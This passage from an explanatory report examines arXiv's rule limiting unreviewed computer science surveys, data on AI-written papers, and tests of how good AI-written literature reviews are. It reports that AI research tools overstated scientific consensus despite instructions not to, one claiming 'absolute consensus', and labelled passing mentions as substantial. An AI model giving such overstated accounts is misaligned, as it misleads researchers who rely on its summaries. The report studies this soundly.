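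|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as AI-written from the abstract | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Share still flagged from the full text | 26% | 16% |
| Estimated number posted | 12,000 | 141,000 |
| Estimated number flagged from the abstract | 4,783 | 26,801 |

AI-written text is therefore more common in reviews, as arXiv had said, but reviews make up only about 15% of the flagged papers. The estimates don't fit together exactly, since 23.3% of 141,000 is nearly 33,000, but the larger number would only strengthen the conclusion. The 43.3% is the least certain figure because it seems to rest on roughly 100 reviews, so the true share could be about ten points higher or lower. Many authors also seem to have used AI mainly for the abstract. From 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged the full text of only 33 of the 65 reviews whose abstracts it had flagged.

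Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. By their classification, reviews and position papers make up 49% of papers in the Computers and Society section, 6% in Machine Learning and 2% in Computer Vision.

The study provides less evidence on arXiv's other complaint, that many reviews are thin. It measures whether a person or AI wrote the text, and a careful survey can have an AI-written abstract. It also covers only papers that arXiv posted, because arXiv didn't share data on those it rejected.

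Under the rule, a survey first posted in arXiv's computer science category after October 2025 should have passed peer review, but an older one may not have. Authors can still post unreviewed surveys elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, has invited Stanford's computer scientists to do so.

Despite the rule, arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every author, in all subjects, to two submissions a month. The number of new papers still reached 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time arXiv's volunteer moderators have.

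### How good AI-written surveys are

*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys written by four AI systems on 20 computer science topics with well-regarded human surveys. A language model scored each survey's content from 1 to 5. When it was given one survey at a time, the four systems averaged between 4.97 and 5.00, and the human surveys averaged 4.94. When it was also given the human survey as the standard for a 5, the AI averages fell to between 4.03 and 4.42. A chatbot's praise for a single survey is therefore very weak evidence that the survey is good.

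Sun and colleagues also wrote detailed questions from passages in human surveys and checked whether the AI surveys answered them. The AI surveys scored between 1.5 and 3.2 out of 10. The test favours human surveys because the questions came from them, but it still shows what the AI surveys lacked. They read fluently and nearly always discussed the future of the topic, but they rarely connected ideas from different areas or explained how specific methods differed. Several of the systems used GPT-4o, which is now old.

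Al Kalbani and colleagues tested six newer tools, in the versions available in July and August 2026. They started from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Its authors had found 102 articles that use the phrase, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 only mention it. Five tools searched for the articles. Then three tools received all 102 as files, classified them, and each wrote a synthesis. Two experts rated each synthesis from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written it.

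| Tool | Articles found (of 102) | Found with a university library login | Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | Average rating from each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 | 66 | 3.3 and 2.9 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – | – | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – | – | – |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 | 34 | 4.3 and 2.8 |
| Claude (web) | 7 | – | – | – |
| NotebookLM | – | – | 65 | 3.7 and 2.8 |

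The five tools together found 57 articles, and each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 that matter most. The library login helped by opening subscription journals and by getting the tools past websites that block automated visitors. Before it had the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society, although the society makes its articles free after a year. Machine learning papers are mostly free online, so tools would probably meet fewer barriers there.

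All three tools that classified the articles recognised the 18 substantial ones, but they also labelled as substantial many that only mentioned the topic in passing. A survey based on such a classification would make a topic look better studied than it is.

The experts found the syntheses mostly accurate but not very insightful. All three tools overstated how far researchers agree, although they had been instructed not to claim a consensus without evidence. One tool claimed "absolute consensus". One synthesis also described the plume as moist air, repeating a mistake that appears in several of the articles. The plume was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader who checked that synthesis against its sources would have found support for the error.

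No tool invented a reference in the scored searches or the syntheses. The only invented reference came from a NotebookLM search that Al Kalbani and colleagues excluded because the tool had used the published review's own data. Checking that references exist would therefore have caught almost nothing.

The test covers one topic, with one run per tool. The instructions penalized unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation, which may explain some of the dullness. The two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently. One of them had led the original review, so he knew the topic well but may have preferred syntheses that resembled his own.

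### Whether review papers still have a purpose

Smyth and Cunningham think review papers may be losing their purpose. Researchers already publish so many that each attracts less attention. Between 2000–2009 and 2015–2024, citations of the typical meta-analysis fell from 1.40 times the average for its field and year to 0.81, and those of the typical systematic review fell from 1.04 to 0.86. The decline began around the time software for producing such reviews appeared. If anyone can now get a summary of any topic from a chatbot, Smyth and Cunningham expect a great many low-effort reviews and a further loss of status for review papers.

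Part of the reply is in their own figures, where narrative reviews rose from 0.60 to 0.69 over the same periods, perhaps because they depend on interpretation, which the older software couldn't automate. That protection may not last, since in 2024 narrative reviews had the strongest signs of AI writing of any type of paper, judging by how often words such as "delve" appeared in the abstracts. The differences were small, and the citation data end just as chatbots were becoming common.

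*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community* accepts that a survey which only summarises is now worth little, but argues that surveys still matter and that their authors should explain why some ideas worked and how methods relate. The SurveyBench results and the experts' ratings of the Spanish plume syntheses suggest that AI tools have been weakest at this. Unlike a summary that a chatbot writes for one person, a published survey also has named authors who put their reputations behind it, and other researchers can cite, criticise and correct it.

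Al Kalbani and colleagues add that doctoral students learn their field by writing reviews, so a student who leaves the work to a tool learns less, even if the text is good.

The DDoS paper proposes replacing one-off surveys with "dynamic live surveys". A language model would add summaries of new papers within hours, experts would revise the categories and comparisons, and a public history would record every change. This would address both outdated surveys and duplicate surveys by different teams. It would still depend on experts giving their time to a page that is never finished, so the proposal would give contributors credit, such as co-authorship of archived versions.
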